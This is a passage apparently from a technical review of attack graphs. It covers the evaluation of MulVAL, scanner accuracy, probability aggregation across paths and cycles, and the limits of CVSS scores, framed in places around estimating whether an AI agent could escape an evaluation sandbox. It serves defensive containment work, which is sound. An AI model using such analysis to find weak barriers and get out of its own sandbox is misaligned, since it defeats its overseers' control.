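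Another objection is that the networks were unrealistically weak, and some machines hadn't been updated for a decade. The researchers respond that old and well-known flaws should have made MulVAL's task easier, because there is plenty of information about them. This response is convincing for the attacks MulVAL missed, but less so for the 74 machines that the teams didn't compromise, since a network with so many flaws contains more paths than two teams could try in two days. The range also had no custom-built applications. The results therefore can't show how MulVAL would perform in an environment with up-to-date public software and some custom code, where a catalogue of known flaws is less helpful.

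The researchers accept that the test partly measured the Nexpose scanner rather than attack graphs. But MulVAL would still have missed 27 of the 40 attacks if Nexpose had reported every flaw that the teams used. They add that it is fair to treat the scanner as part of the method, because researchers promote attack graphs as a way to make automatic predictions from scans.

This objection still has some merit, because programmers could fix the rule about privileges. Sommestad and Sandström suggest fixing it by using published ratings of a vulnerability's impact or by assuming the worst. They see little theoretical reason to doubt the logic of attack graph tools when the input is correct. They also expect their results to apply to TVA and NetSPA, which have similar weaknesses. That expectation is reasonable for the dependence on scanners, but the error about privileges came from how MulVAL itself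 treats remote exploits.

Another defence of MulVAL is that its graphs are "possibilistic", meaning that they show what could happen, however unlikely. On this reading, MulVAL was not wrong about the 74 machines that it predicted could be compromised but were not, though it was still wrong about the 34 that were compromised contrary to its predictions. The researchers also point out that a tool designed for the worst case would have assumed that a remote exploit might give root privileges, and MulVAL did not. A graph that shows only what is possible also does not show how likely an escape is.

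The researchers consider two other possible sources of bias. The teams chose their own targets, and a random selection of attacks would probably have included more hopeless ones, which MulVAL could have classified correctly. But real attackers don't choose at random either. The teams could also have kept poor records, so the researchers compared the logs with screen recordings from half of the attackers. They found some unreported failures but nothing that would change the result.

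Sommestad and Sandström ask other researchers to interpret their findings cautiously and to run more tests, including tests of methods that rank the paths. In the meantime, they recommend expecting less from attack graphs as a practical tool for prediction.

### How much scanners miss

Like Nexpose, other scanners miss vulnerabilities. *A quantitative evaluation of vulnerability scanning* (Holm, Sommestad and colleagues, 2011) tested seven popular scanners on a network of 28 machines. None found every vulnerability, and Sommestad and Sandström summarise the result as a detection rate of about half. The scanners were more accurate on Windows than on Linux. They were usable when given login details for the machines, which the builders of an evaluation environment could supply.

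*Evaluation of two vulnerability scanners accuracy and consistency in a cyber range* (Hyllienmark, 2019) examined Nexpose again, along with the scanner OpenVAS. It measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of reports that are correct with the share of real flaws that the scanner finds, and has a maximum of 1. Nexpose scored 0.96 for identifying applications but only 0.78 for identifying vulnerabilities. Combining the two scanners' reports improved the vulnerability score by 8%. Neither scanner gave fully consistent results over three scans, and Hyllienmark concluded that they were not good enough for a reliable inventory of a cyber range.

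Part of the difficulty is that many scanners infer flaws from a program's version number. A program can keep its old number after a repair, or have a vulnerable version but a safe configuration. *Trust but Verify* (Huang, Griffioen and colleagues, 2025) tested scanners on 43 containers, isolated packages of a program and the software it needs. Of these, 19 were known to be vulnerable and 24 were known not to be. Nuclei, which sends harmless test requests to check for a flaw, found 15 of the 19 and raised no false alarms. Shodan, a commercial service that scans the whole internet and often relies on version information, found 12 and raised two false alarms, both on safe containers with the same version number as a vulnerable one.

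The sample is small, and a service that scans the internet from outside has less information than a tester with full access. But scanners disagree even when they can inspect all of the software. In *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*, Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026) ran three vulnerability scanners on 52,895 container images, the files from which containers start. The images came from Docker Hub, a public library that developers use as a starting point for their own systems.

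The scanners reported 80.7 million distinct vulnerabilities, counting each combination of image, software package and flaw separately. Only 2.7% of these were reported by all three scanners, and 66.8% were reported by just one. No single scanner reported more than 66.9% of the total. One scanner, Trivy, failed to run properly on about a fifth of the images, which explains some but not most of the disagreement.

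These figures measure agreement, not accuracy, because nobody knows which of the 80.7 million reports are correct. Some of the disagreement is also about names. *Vexed by VEX tools* (Churakova et al., 2025) compared seven container scanners and identified differences in how databases name flaws as the most important cause of inconsistency. The two most similar scanners, Trivy and Grype, scored 69.4%, where 100% would mean identical reports. Limiting the comparison to flaws with CVE identifiers raised this only to 76%.

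The choice of scanner can therefore determine which paths appear in an attack graph. Combining several scanners would reduce the number of missing paths but might also add false ones. Kapelinski and colleagues found at least one reported vulnerability in 96.3% of the images and a critical one in 93.4%, but did not confirm that an attacker could exploit any of them. A graph that treated every reported vulnerability as exploitable could flag almost everything, as the loosest version of the 2012 analysis did.

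### Later tests

Tests that compare an attack graph's predictions with independent attacks still appear to be rare. Most later evaluations use a different standard.

Some evaluations rely on experts. In *From product recommendation to cyber-attack prediction* (2018), five IT specialists judged whether six predicted attack paths were plausible and how important they were. *Empirical evaluation of a threat modeling language as a cybersecurity assessment tool* (Katsikeas, Rencelj Ling and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger comparison, which used attack graphs built with a language for describing computer systems and the attacks on them. It found that simulations on these graphs gave better assessments than human experts did on average. This is the most encouraging of the later results, but it does not show how often a predicted attack would succeed against a real system.

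Other researchers have used attack graphs in exercises or simulations without testing the graphs' predictions. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a system that generated attack paths for a defence exercise with 46 machines, and evaluates the quality of the training. In *A Quantitative Framework for the Validation of Twin-Based Cyber Defense*, Baiardi and Sammartino (2025) simulate thousands of intrusions on a model of a network. Their "validation" checks that the simulated attacker has the privileges needed for each step and gains the right ones afterwards. An attack could pass these checks and still fail on the real network, and the simulation would miss any flaw absent from the model.

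*SCyTAG* (Tayouri, Duani and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a practical test, because it carries out attacks on running machines. It takes a report of a known attack, uses MulVAL to find how that attack could proceed through an organisation's network, and builds a replica of the parts involved. An automated program then performs the attack on the replica. This can reveal that a predicted path doesn't work, which would help with errors like those for 74 machines in the Swedish exercise. It can't uncover errors like those for the other 34, because the replica contains only the machines and connections in MulVAL's graph.

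## How an attack graph is turned into a probability of compromise

An attack graph on its own shows only which attacks are possible. To estimate how likely they are, an analyst assigns each step a probability and combines these probabilities along the paths of the graph. The calculation is mostly ordinary probability theory, but it becomes difficult when several paths share a step or a path loops back on itself, and real networks often have both problems.

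### Component and cumulative metrics

Singhal and Ou distinguish two kinds of metric. A component metric is the probability that a single step succeeds once everything it requires is in place. A cumulative metric is the probability that an attacker who starts outside the system gains a particular privilege within it. It depends on the component metrics and on which machines can contact which others.

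Their first example is a web server that sits behind a firewall and has a flaw in its Apache software. The flaw is hard to exploit, so the exploit has a component metric of 0.2. The firewall leaves the port open, so contacting the server takes no skill and has a metric of 1. The cumulative metric for control of the web server is therefore also 0.2.

The second example adds a database server that accepts connections only from the web server and has a flaw with a component metric of 0.6. The attacker has to exploit the web server's flaw first, so the cumulative metric for the database server is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The database flaw has a high severity score of 8.5 out of 10 when judged alone, but it adds little risk in this network because an attacker can rarely reach it.

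Singhal and Ou derive the component metrics for software flaws from CVSS ratings, which is itself questionable. The calculations below take the component metrics as given.

### The rules for AND and OR

Wang and colleagues set out rules in 2008 for combining probabilities across a whole graph. They write p(e) for the component metric of an exploit e, and P(e) for its cumulative metric. If e requires the conditions c₁, c₂, …, cₙ, then

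P(e) = p(e) × P(c₁) × P(c₂) × … × P(cₙ).

A condition that holds from the start has a probability of 1. If either of two exploits can bring about a condition c, then

P(c) = P(e₁) + P(e₂) − P(e₁) × P(e₂).

The subtraction corrects for attackers who succeed in both ways, because the sum counts them twice. With k exploits, the attacker fails to reach the condition only if every exploit fails, so the rule becomes

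P(c) = 1 − (1 − P(e₁)) × (1 − P(e₂)) × … × (1 − P(eₖ)).

Wang and colleagues apply the rules to the three-machine network, in which an attacker at a workstation wants full privileges on a database server. They assign a probability of 0.8 to each upload of a list of trusted machines, 0.9 to each remote shell login, and only 0.1 to each buffer overflow, because overflows take more skill.

| Step or privilege | Calculation | Cumulative probability |
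|---|---|---|
| Upload to the file server | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Remote shell login to the file server | 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Overflow of ssh on the file server | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Regular privileges on the file server | 0.72 + 0.1 − 0.72 × 0.1 | 0.748 |
| Upload from the file server to the database server | 0.748 × 0.8 | 0.60 |
| Remote shell login from the file server to the database server | 0.60 × 0.9 | 0.54 |
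| Direct upload and remote shell login to the database server | 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Regular privileges on the database server | 0.54 + 0.72 − 0.54 × 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Full privileges on the database server | 0.87 × 0.1 | 0.087 |

The attacker has an 87% chance of gaining regular privileges on the database server but only an 8.7% chance of gaining full privileges. Every path to full privileges ends with the local overflow, so the chance of gaining them can't exceed that exploit's component metric of 0.1. An error in that metric changes the result proportionally, so if the overflow were twice as likely to succeed, the chance of full compromise would double.

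### When paths share a step

The OR rule assumes that the different ways of reaching a condition succeed or fail independently. In the three-machine network, the routes into each server share no uncertain step, so nothing in the graph gives reason to doubt the assumption. *Aggregating vulnerability metrics in enterprise networks using attack graphs* (Homer, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) reports that such separation is rare in graphs of working networks, where paths often share exploits.

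Treating attack paths as independent can overstate the probability of compromise when the paths share an exploit. Suppose an attacker must first succeed with one exploit, and can then use any of five others to reach the goal. Each exploit has a 0.5 probability of success. The chance that at least one of the five works is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 0.97, but the attacker gets to try them only half the time, so the correct probability of compromise is about 0.48. If the five paths are treated as independent, each has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and together they give 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 0.76. This is too high because it counts the first exploit as five separate attempts, when all five paths depend on the same attempt.

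The AND rule can err in the opposite direction. If an exploit requires two privileges that both depend on the same earlier step, multiplying their probabilities counts the difficulty of that step twice, which makes the attack look harder than it is.

The remedy is to split the calculation into cases. Homer and colleagues find the privileges at which the paths divide, and consider separately what happens if the attacker has each of them and if not. Within each case, the remaining steps are independent and the simple rules work. The final probability is the average over the cases, weighted by how likely each case is. For a set of steps N and a set of dividing privileges D,

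Pr[N] = Σ_D ( ∏_{n∈N} Pr[n | D] ) × Pr[D],

where the sum covers every combination of gained and not gained for the privileges in D.

*A Sound and Practical Approach to Quantifying Security Risk in Enterprise Networks* (Homer, Ou and Schmidt) describes an earlier version of the method and includes an example with five machines or groups of machines. An attacker on the internet can contact a web server and the VPN server that remote staff use to reach the internal network. The web server can contact a database server. The VPN server can contact two groups of workstations, and each group can contact the database server through its own application. Every exploit has a probability of 0.75.

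Both workstation routes depend on the VPN server, so the calculation divides there:

1. With probability 0.25, the attacker fails to take over the VPN server, and both workstation routes fail.
2. With probability 0.75, the attacker takes it over. Each workstation route then needs two more exploits and succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. Both fail with probability 0.4375², or about 0.19.
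3. Overall, both workstation routes fail with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.19, or about 0.39.
4. The route through the web server also needs two exploits, so it fails with probability 0.4375.
5. The attacker reaches the database server unless all three routes fail, so the probability is 1 − 0.39 × 0.4375, or about 0.83.

The web server and the VPN server each have a 0.75 probability of compromise. The database server is the machine most likely to be compromised, although nobody can contact it directly from the internet. Patching the flaw that the web server can reach lowers the database server's probability to 0.61. Making the VPN server harder to exploit, which cuts its own probability from 0.75 to 0.25, lowers the database server's only to 0.65.

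### When the graph has a cycle

The rules work out each probability from the ones before it. If control of one server lets an attacker take over a second, and control of the second lets the attacker take over the first, neither probability can come first. Wang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of cycle:

- Some cycles have no way in, because each exploit needs a condition that only another exploit in the cycle can bring about. No attacker can ever start, so every probability in the cycle is zero.
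- Some have one way in. The arrow that leads back to the entrance adds nothing, since the attacker has already been there, and the analyst can delete it.
- Some have several ways in. The arrow that leads back to one entrance may also be part of a real path from another, so the analyst can't simply delete it.

Their general solution is to count only the first time an attacker reaches each exploit or condition. To find its probability, they delete every arrow that leaves it, remove anything an attacker can then no longer reach, and apply the ordinary rules to the rest. If two servers are both open to attack from outside, the probability for the first includes direct attacks and attacks through the second, but it doesn't count an attacker again for moving from the first server to the second and returning.

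This calculation has to be repeated for every point in the cycle that has more than one incoming arrow, starting from the full graph each time. Using one point's result to calculate another's would bring back the circular paths.

This solves the problem of cycles but not of shared steps, because Wang and colleagues still combine the remaining paths as if they were independent. Homer and colleagues deal with both problems using a program that traces the paths without loops and splits the calculation into cases. The program doesn't need to unfold the graph, which would mean copying each part of a cycle until no path visits the same privilege twice. For a realistic network of nine machines, unfolding increased the graph from 86 nodes to 1,720.

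The calculation can still be slow. The 2009 program took 4 seconds on one network of nine machines and eight and a half minutes on another, which was modelled on a power grid's control system. On networks where every machine could contact every other, it took 6 seconds for five machines and almost 55 minutes for eight. The time depended more on the number of connections than on the number of machines, so a small evaluation environment with few internal barriers could take longer to analyse than a larger one with many.

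*Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2020) instead treats the attack graph as an electronic logic circuit made of AND and OR gates. Its algorithm calculates the probabilities without deleting any arrows or classifying the cycles.

### Attack graphs as Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a graph of uncertain events in which each event's probability depends on the events that lead to it. *Measuring Network Security Using Dynamic Bayesian Network* (Frigault, Wang and colleagues, 2008) converts an attack graph into a Bayesian network by giving every exploit a table of its probability for each combination of earlier successes and failures.

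In their example, exploits A and B each have a probability of 0.3, and exploit C becomes possible if either succeeds. The table for C lists a probability of 0 if both A and B failed, and 0.4 otherwise. At least one of A and B succeeds with probability 0.51, so the probability of C is 0.51 × 0.4 = 0.204.

The simple rules give the same answer here, but a table can also describe dependence that the graph's arrows leave out. An attacker who has exploited a flaw on one machine will probably find the same flaw easier to exploit on the next. An analyst can represent this by entering a higher probability for the second exploit when the first has succeeded.

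Frigault and colleagues also let the probabilities change over time, for example when someone publishes a working exploit or the software's maker releases a patch. They make a copy of the network for each period and link the copies. In one example, the attacker needs two exploits in sequence. Their probabilities in the first period are 0.64 and 0.85, so the attacker has a 54% chance of completing both. An exploit that has succeeded in one period counts as certain in the next. Agents at OpenAI similarly passed discoveries from one run to another, though Frigault and colleagues were modeling changes in vulnerabilities.

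### The cost of an exact answer

The tables give the probability of each event when its causes are known. A tester wants the overall probability that the attacker reaches the target, which requires a sum over every possible combination of events. For events X₁ to Xₙ, the probability of one combination is

p(X₁, …, Xₙ) = p(X₁ | causes of X₁) × … × p(Xₙ | causes of Xₙ),

and n yes-or-no events have 2ⁿ combinations. Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2015), in *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*, calculate that a complete table for only 40 events would take up 8,192 gigabytes of memory. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Some algorithms are fast on many graphs, however, and the researchers compared two of them.

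Variable elimination deals with one event at a time and never builds the complete table. The three-machine network has seven events in their version, so the complete table would have 128 entries. Variable elimination needs a table of at most 16 entries, or 8 if it takes the events in a better order. But the analyst has to rerun it for each event whose probability they want.

The junction tree algorithm puts closely linked events into groups and arranges the groups in a tree. It then passes a summary of each group's probabilities to neighbouring groups, combines it with their own probabilities, and passes the result on. Once the summaries have crossed the tree in both directions, the algorithm can calculate the probabilities of the events in each group, so one run gives the probability of every event in the graph.

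Muñoz-González and colleagues tested both algorithms on artificial graphs. On random graphs with 130 nodes and at most two causes for each event, the junction tree took less than a second on average and variable elimination took almost 1,000 seconds. With up to four causes for each event, variable elimination ran out of memory beyond 60 nodes. The researchers gave the junction tree a good order of events and variable elimination a random one, which explains part of the difference. They would expect the two algorithms to use similar amounts of memory if both used the same order.

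The largest random graphs had 220 nodes. The researchers reached 1,000 nodes with graphs made of small clusters with few links between them, like a company network divided into departments. The amount of computation depends mainly on the largest group of events that the algorithm must handle together, which stays small when the clusters are small. The researchers estimate that graphs with hundreds of nodes would usually correspond to company networks with thousands of machines. For a realistic small business network, the whole calculation took less than 0.05 seconds.

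An analyst can also update a Bayesian attack graph during an attack. If a monitor detects that the attacker controls a machine, the analyst sets that machine's probability of compromise to 1 and recalculates the others. The recalculation took less than a second on the clustered graphs. In an evaluation environment, the same calculation could estimate how likely the remaining barriers are to hold after the first has failed.

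The result of such an update depends on the probability the analyst assigns to the attacker's starting point. Some earlier work set this below 1 to reflect doubt about the attacker's ability or intentions. Muñoz-González and colleagues show that this can mislead, because with a starting probability of 0.7, evidence of a break-in on one route raises the probabilities on every other route, even though the attacker may never have tried them. They recommend a starting probability of 1, which removes the effect.

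Only the arithmetic is exact. The model assumes that all attackers have the same skills, that the probabilities don't change during an attack, and that exploiting a flaw on one machine makes it no easier on another. It also leaves out unknown flaws, insiders and attacks that trick people. The researchers describe how to add some of these, but an analyst would still have to supply the probabilities.

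### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly apply these rules to new kinds of system. *BSAGIoT* (2025) uses the AND and OR rules for networks of internet-connected devices. *Host Attack Graph for Botnet Propagation* (2026) calculates the chance that an attacker gains a user's privileges on a single machine, and uses the result to find the chance of gaining root. Every path in its example depends on the same vulnerability. It lists the possible combinations of vulnerabilities in a truth table, which avoids counting the shared one twice, but the table doubles in size with each extra vulnerability.

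*Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (2025) calculates the chance that an attacker who starts on one machine can reach another within K steps. It stores the chances for all pairs of machines in a grid and extends the grid by one step at a time. If X holds the chances so far and Y the chances of one further step, the new paths from machine i to machine j have a combined probability of

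Z_ij = 1 − ∏ₘ (1 − X_im × Y_mj),

where m runs over every machine that the attacker could pass through. This is the OR rule again, with its assumption of independence. The paper acknowledges that the assumption may fail when, for example, several paths use the same stolen credential. Homer and colleagues had described this kind of error in 2009.

Another approach models an attack as it spreads over time. *Resilient Multi-Agent Target Localization and Tracking via BAG-Aware Mutual Information Maximization* (2026) does this for a network of devices that track a target together. In its model, whether an attacker controls a device at one moment depends on which devices the attacker controlled the moment before. Cycles then cause no difficulty, because every arrow leads from an earlier moment to a later one. The model also allows for monitors that miss some compromised devices.

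### The NIST case study

Singhal and Ou use their third example, which has cycles and shared steps, to compare possible repairs. A company has a web server that anyone on the internet can contact, a database server with sensitive data, and a group of staff workstations. The database server accepts connections from the web server and the workstations. Each of the three has one known flaw, and the attacker starts on the internet.

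The exploits against the web server and database server still have component metrics of 0.2 and 0.6. The workstations have a flaw in Internet Explorer with a metric of 0.9, but the attacker can use it only if someone visits a harmful web page. The probability that a member of staff visits a site run by the attacker is 0.8. The attacker could also take over the company's own web server and wait for staff to visit it, and the probability of such a visit is 0.5. Both probabilities are the analyst's estimates of how staff behave.

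With the method of Homer and colleagues, Singhal and Ou calculated the probability of compromise for the original network and for four possible changes:

| Change | Web server | Workstations | Database server |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Patch the web server | 0 | 0.72 (0.74 in the NIST report) | 0.43 |
| Patch the database server | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Patch the workstations | 0.2 | 0 | 0.12 |
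| Block the workstations from the database server | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.12 |

Staff reach a harmful page through the attacker's own site with probability 0.8, or through the company's web server with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The probability that they reach one by at least one of these routes is 1 − (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.82. Multiplying this by 0.9, the probability that the browser exploit works, gives a probability of 0.74 that the workstation is compromised.

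Patching the web server removes the second route and leaves a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The 2013 paper by Homer and colleagues, which repeats the case study, gives this value. The 0.74 in the NIST report is probably an error, because the report's figure for the database server after this patch, 0.43, is 0.72 × 0.6, rounded.

Patching the web server barely helps the database server. Although the web server is the only machine that accepts connections from the internet, most successful attacks go through the workstations. Patching the workstations lowers the database server's probability of compromise from 0.47 to 0.12 and protects the workstations too. Blocking their connection to the database server protects that server equally well without a patch, but leaves the workstations exposed.

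Patching the database server reduces its probability of compromise to 0 but takes it offline for a time. A probability of 0 means only that no path to the server remains in the graph, which did not guarantee safety in the Swedish exercise. Singhal and Ou write that the patch removes the "known risk", and they don't recommend any single change for every organisation.

The paper lists several unsolved problems. It was unclear whether the methods would work for networks with hundreds of machines that each run several applications. Someone still had to collect much of the information about each exploit by hand. Cycles in the graph needed careful treatment, and CVSS ratings such as "high", "medium" and "low" were too coarse. There was also no established way to include zero-day vulnerabilities. Later algorithms have made the most progress on network size and cycles, which are problems of calculation,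 and less on the other three, which concern what goes into the graph.

### Dependence that the graph leaves out

In *An empirical study of a vulnerability metric aggregation method*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues tested Homer and colleagues' method on seven Windows servers at Kansas State University. One server had 67 known vulnerabilities in four applications, including 62 in Firefox. Another had only four, in two applications. The method gave these servers probabilities of compromise of 0.99 and 0.89, which seemed too close together.

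The servers' administrator pointed out that ten flaws in one application are less dangerous than one flaw in each of ten applications. An attacker who doesn't know how to attack Firefox gains little from finding more flaws in it. The calculation had treated each flaw as a separate chance of success, so a dozen or more flaws pushed almost any server's probability of compromise close to 1.

The same problem can make an attack look harder than it is. Suppose an attacker has to exploit the same flaw on two machines in turn, each with a probability of 0.6. The graph gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. But an attacker who succeeds on the first machine will almost certainly succeed on the second, so the true probability is close to 0.6. Likewise, the estimated probability of escaping through two barriers that run the same software could be too low. This is the more dangerous error for containment, because it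 makes the second barrier seem to add protection that it doesn't.

The researchers corrected both errors by adding a node for each application that represents the attacker's ability to exploit it. Every exploit against the application succeeds if the attacker has that ability and fails otherwise. This changed the two servers' probabilities to 0.98 and 0.73, which matched the administrator's judgement better.

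The administrator still didn't accept that both servers were at high risk. Most of the flaws were in programs that someone would have to open on the server, which rarely happened. The researchers had set the probability of this at 0.8 for every server. They traced the high results to this number but left correcting it to future work. They also compared their results with an expert's opinion, not with the outcomes of actual attacks on the servers.

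### What the final number means

Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows everything in the attack graph, tries every path in it, and is certain to attack. The result is the probability that this attacker succeeds on at least one path, provided that the graph is complete, the component metrics are right, and the model includes any dependence between steps. Singhal and Ou call a cumulative metric an "absolute probability" to distinguish it from the conditional probability of a single step, but it is still conditional on all of these assumptions.

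In Wang and colleagues' interpretation, a component metric also depends on whether attackers choose to use the exploit, so an easy exploit that few of them notice has a low value. The two interpretations use the same formulas with different inputs, so an analyst who takes a component metric from one and reads the result under the other will get the wrong answer.

A calculation that assumes an AI agent tries every path in the graph could greatly overstate the risk, because an agent with a limited budget may stop after one or two attempts. A path missing from the graph would make the calculation understate the risk. The two errors have unrelated causes, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

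Homer and colleagues accept that the component metrics will always be imprecise, but they defend the calculation. They argue that an administrator may not care about the difference between 30% and 35% but will notice the difference between 30% and 90%. They add that a sound method of combining the numbers makes errors easier to find, because a strange result must come from the inputs or the assumptions. The university server example supports this second point, since the researchers traced both of the administrator's objections to a cause.

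The first point is convincing when testers are choosing between repairs. In the NIST case study, patching the workstations would still protect the database server better than patching the web server, even if the estimates of staff behaviour were somewhat wrong. The point is less helpful when testers want to know what fraction of runs will end in an escape, because then the probability itself must be accurate.

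## Why CVSS scores make poor probabilities

To calculate a probability of compromise, an analyst needs to know how likely an attacker is to succeed with each exploit in the graph. Most published work takes this number, called the component metric, from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of known vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. According to *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs*, practical tools such as MulVAL also do this. CVSS scores are free and public, and scanners usually report them with each vulnerability, but they measure severity rather than an attacker's chance of success.

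### How a base score is built

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a US non-profit, has maintained CVSS since 2005. Most published scores are base scores, which describe a flaw without regard to where the software runs or who might attack it.

In version 3, an analyst rates the flaw on eight metrics. Four concern how easy it is to exploit and three concern the damage. The eighth, scope, records whether an exploit lets the attacker cross a security boundary. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, list the number that stands for each rating:

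| Metric | Ratings and their values when scope is unchanged |
|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network 0.85; adjacent network 0.62; local 0.55; physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low 0.77; high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None 0.85; low 0.62; high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | None 0.85; required 0.62 |
| Loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) | High 0.56; low 0.22; none 0 |

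If the scope is unchanged, the equations are

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A))

Base score = Impact + Exploitability,

with a maximum of 10 and the result rounded up to one decimal place. A flaw with no impact scores 0. If the scope changes, the impact equation is more complicated and includes a term raised to the fifteenth power.

A flaw scores 9.8 if an attacker can exploit it across a network with low complexity, no privileges and no help from a user, and if it gives the attacker complete control. That score combines an exploitability of about 3.9 with an impact of about 5.9. The same flaw with high complexity would score 8.1. If the complexity were still low but the flaw leaked only a little information, it would score 5.3.

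### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification of version 4.0, splits the earlier attack complexity metric in two. Attack complexity now covers only defences the attacker has to get around, such as the random arrangement of a program's memory. A new metric, attack requirements, covers other circumstances an attack depends on, such as a race condition, where the attack works only if two events happen in the right order and the attacker may have to try many times.

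The new version also replaces the scope metric with separate ratings for damage to the vulnerable system and damage to other systems. This is useful for containment because a flaw that lets an agent out of its sandbox harms the system outside.

FIRST replaced the equations as well. It sorted about 15 million combinations of ratings into 270 sets of similar severity, and experts compared examples from the sets. FIRST used their answers to rank the sets from least to most severe, then spread the sets over the available scores. The "critical" sets, for instance, share the scores from 9.0 to 10.0. Small adjustments to the score separate the combinations within a set.

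Users can refine a base score with two more groups of metrics. Threat metrics record whether anyone has published or used an exploit. Environmental metrics describe the user's own system, so a flaw rated "network" can become "adjacent" if the machine is on an isolated network. The builders of an evaluation environment could make this kind of correction, and they would have to do it themselves because public databases usually supply only the base score.

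### Three ways to turn a score into a probability

The simplest way to convert a CVSS base score into a probability is to divide it by ten, as Frigault and colleagues did for their Bayesian networks, so a score of 8.5 becomes 0.85.

Singhal and Ou used only the complexity rating. In version 2 of CVSS, which was current when they wrote, this metric was called access complexity and had three levels. They converted high complexity to a probability of 0.2, medium to 0.6 and low to 0.9.

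*Dynamic Security Risk Management Using Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Poolsappasit, Dewri and Ray, 2012) uses all three of version 2's exploitability metrics and leaves out the impact. It calculates the probability as 2 × AV × AC × Au, where Au depends on how many times the attacker must log in.

The choice makes a large difference even in NIST's small example of a web server and a database server. Under version 2, the web server's flaw had a base score of 7.6 and the database server's flaw had 8.5. The attacker has to exploit both in turn to control the database server:

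| Conversion | Web server flaw | Database flaw | Control of the database server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base score divided by ten | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Three exploitability metrics | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Access complexity only | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |

All three rows describe the same flaws on the same network, but the highest result is more than five times the lowest. The attack graph gives no reason to prefer any one result. A longer path would widen the gap, because the disagreements at each step multiply together.

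### Severity and likelihood

FIRST's own guidance warns against reading a base score as a forecast. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) has a section headed "CVSS Base Score (CVSS-B) Measures Severity, not Risk". The US National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* page also states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk".

The two easy flaws above have scores of 9.8 and 5.3, so dividing by ten gives them probabilities of 0.98 and 0.53. But their exploitability ratings are identical, so an attacker should find them equally easy to use. The scores differ only because of what happens after the exploit succeeds.

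The base score also includes conditions that the attack graph already represents. Under CVSS version 3, a flaw that gives complete control but requires local access and low privileges scores 7.8, compared with 9.8 for one that an attacker can exploit from anywhere. An attack graph already treats local access as a separate condition, so also lowering the flaw's probability for it counts the same obstacle twice. This error makes a sandbox look safer than it is, because an agent that can run commands usually starts with local access.

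The complexity rating avoids both problems, but FIRST specifies that it does not describe how much time or how many attempts an attack takes. High complexity means that the attack fails unless the attacker defeats a particular defence. An attacker with a reliable technique for doing so may succeed nearly every time. The figure of 0.2 could be an average over a mixed group of attackers, but a tester is interested in one agent, whose chance may be close to 0 or 1.

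FIRST also tells analysts to assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the vulnerability and good knowledge of the target. If an attack works only in a certain configuration, analysts assume that the system is configured that way. These assumptions are sensible for comparing vulnerabilities, but they leave out the work of finding a vulnerability and recognising that it is useful, which is a large part of what an agent in an evaluation would have to do.

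### Where the weights come from

In *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute argued that nobody had justified the scoring formula, either formally or with evidence. They also objected that too many organisations treat the base score as the risk a flaw poses to them, according to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*.

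Jonathan Spring, one of those researchers, later helped to test the version 3 formula. Mell and colleagues confirm that the specification gives no reason for the constants, the values of the ratings or the fifteenth power. They write that FIRST's CVSS group created the formula by labelling each of a set of real vulnerabilities with one of five severity levels, then hiring mathematicians to find an equation that would put each vulnerability in the right range of scores. The mathematicians couldn't find one that always did so, and FIRST reported that scores could miss their range by up to 0.5 points.

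Mell and colleagues tested how well the CVSS equation matched the opinions of the people who maintain it. They chose 66 combinations of ratings that together cover 90% of the flaws in the National Vulnerability Database. Twelve experts compared the combinations in pairs and judged whether the two were equally severe or one was more severe or much more severe. A voting procedure merged their answers into a single ranking with minimum gaps between some of the combinations.

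The researchers then looked for the set of scores that obeyed this ranking and was closest to the official scores. The official scores differed from it by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most. The formula's strange constants therefore reproduce expert judgement fairly closely, which is good evidence that the formula isn't arbitrary. But the experts were judging severity, and the test did not compare any score with how often attacks happen or succeed.

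A ranking also contains less information than a probability. A more severe flaw should have a higher score, but nothing fixes how much higher. In version 4.0, the gap between neighbouring sets depends partly on how many sets share a band of scores. Multiplying probabilities along a path requires more than the right order, because 0.8 has to mean success twice as often as 0.4.

### Disagreement between scorers

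Even a perfect formula would need consistent ratings. In an online survey of 196 CVSS users, participants rated some metrics inconsistently for common types of vulnerability, including the top three on a widely used 2022 list of dangerous software weaknesses. In a follow-up survey, 59 of them rated the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% gave different severity ratings than they had the first time.

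So part of the disagreement comes from individual analysts being inconsistent, and relying on one trusted analyst would not remove it. The effect on an attack graph depends on how ratings are converted to probabilities. With Singhal and Ou's values, changing one complexity rating from medium to high cuts a step's probability from 0.6 to 0.2, and the probability of any path that uses the step falls by the same factor.

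### Scores compared with real exploitation

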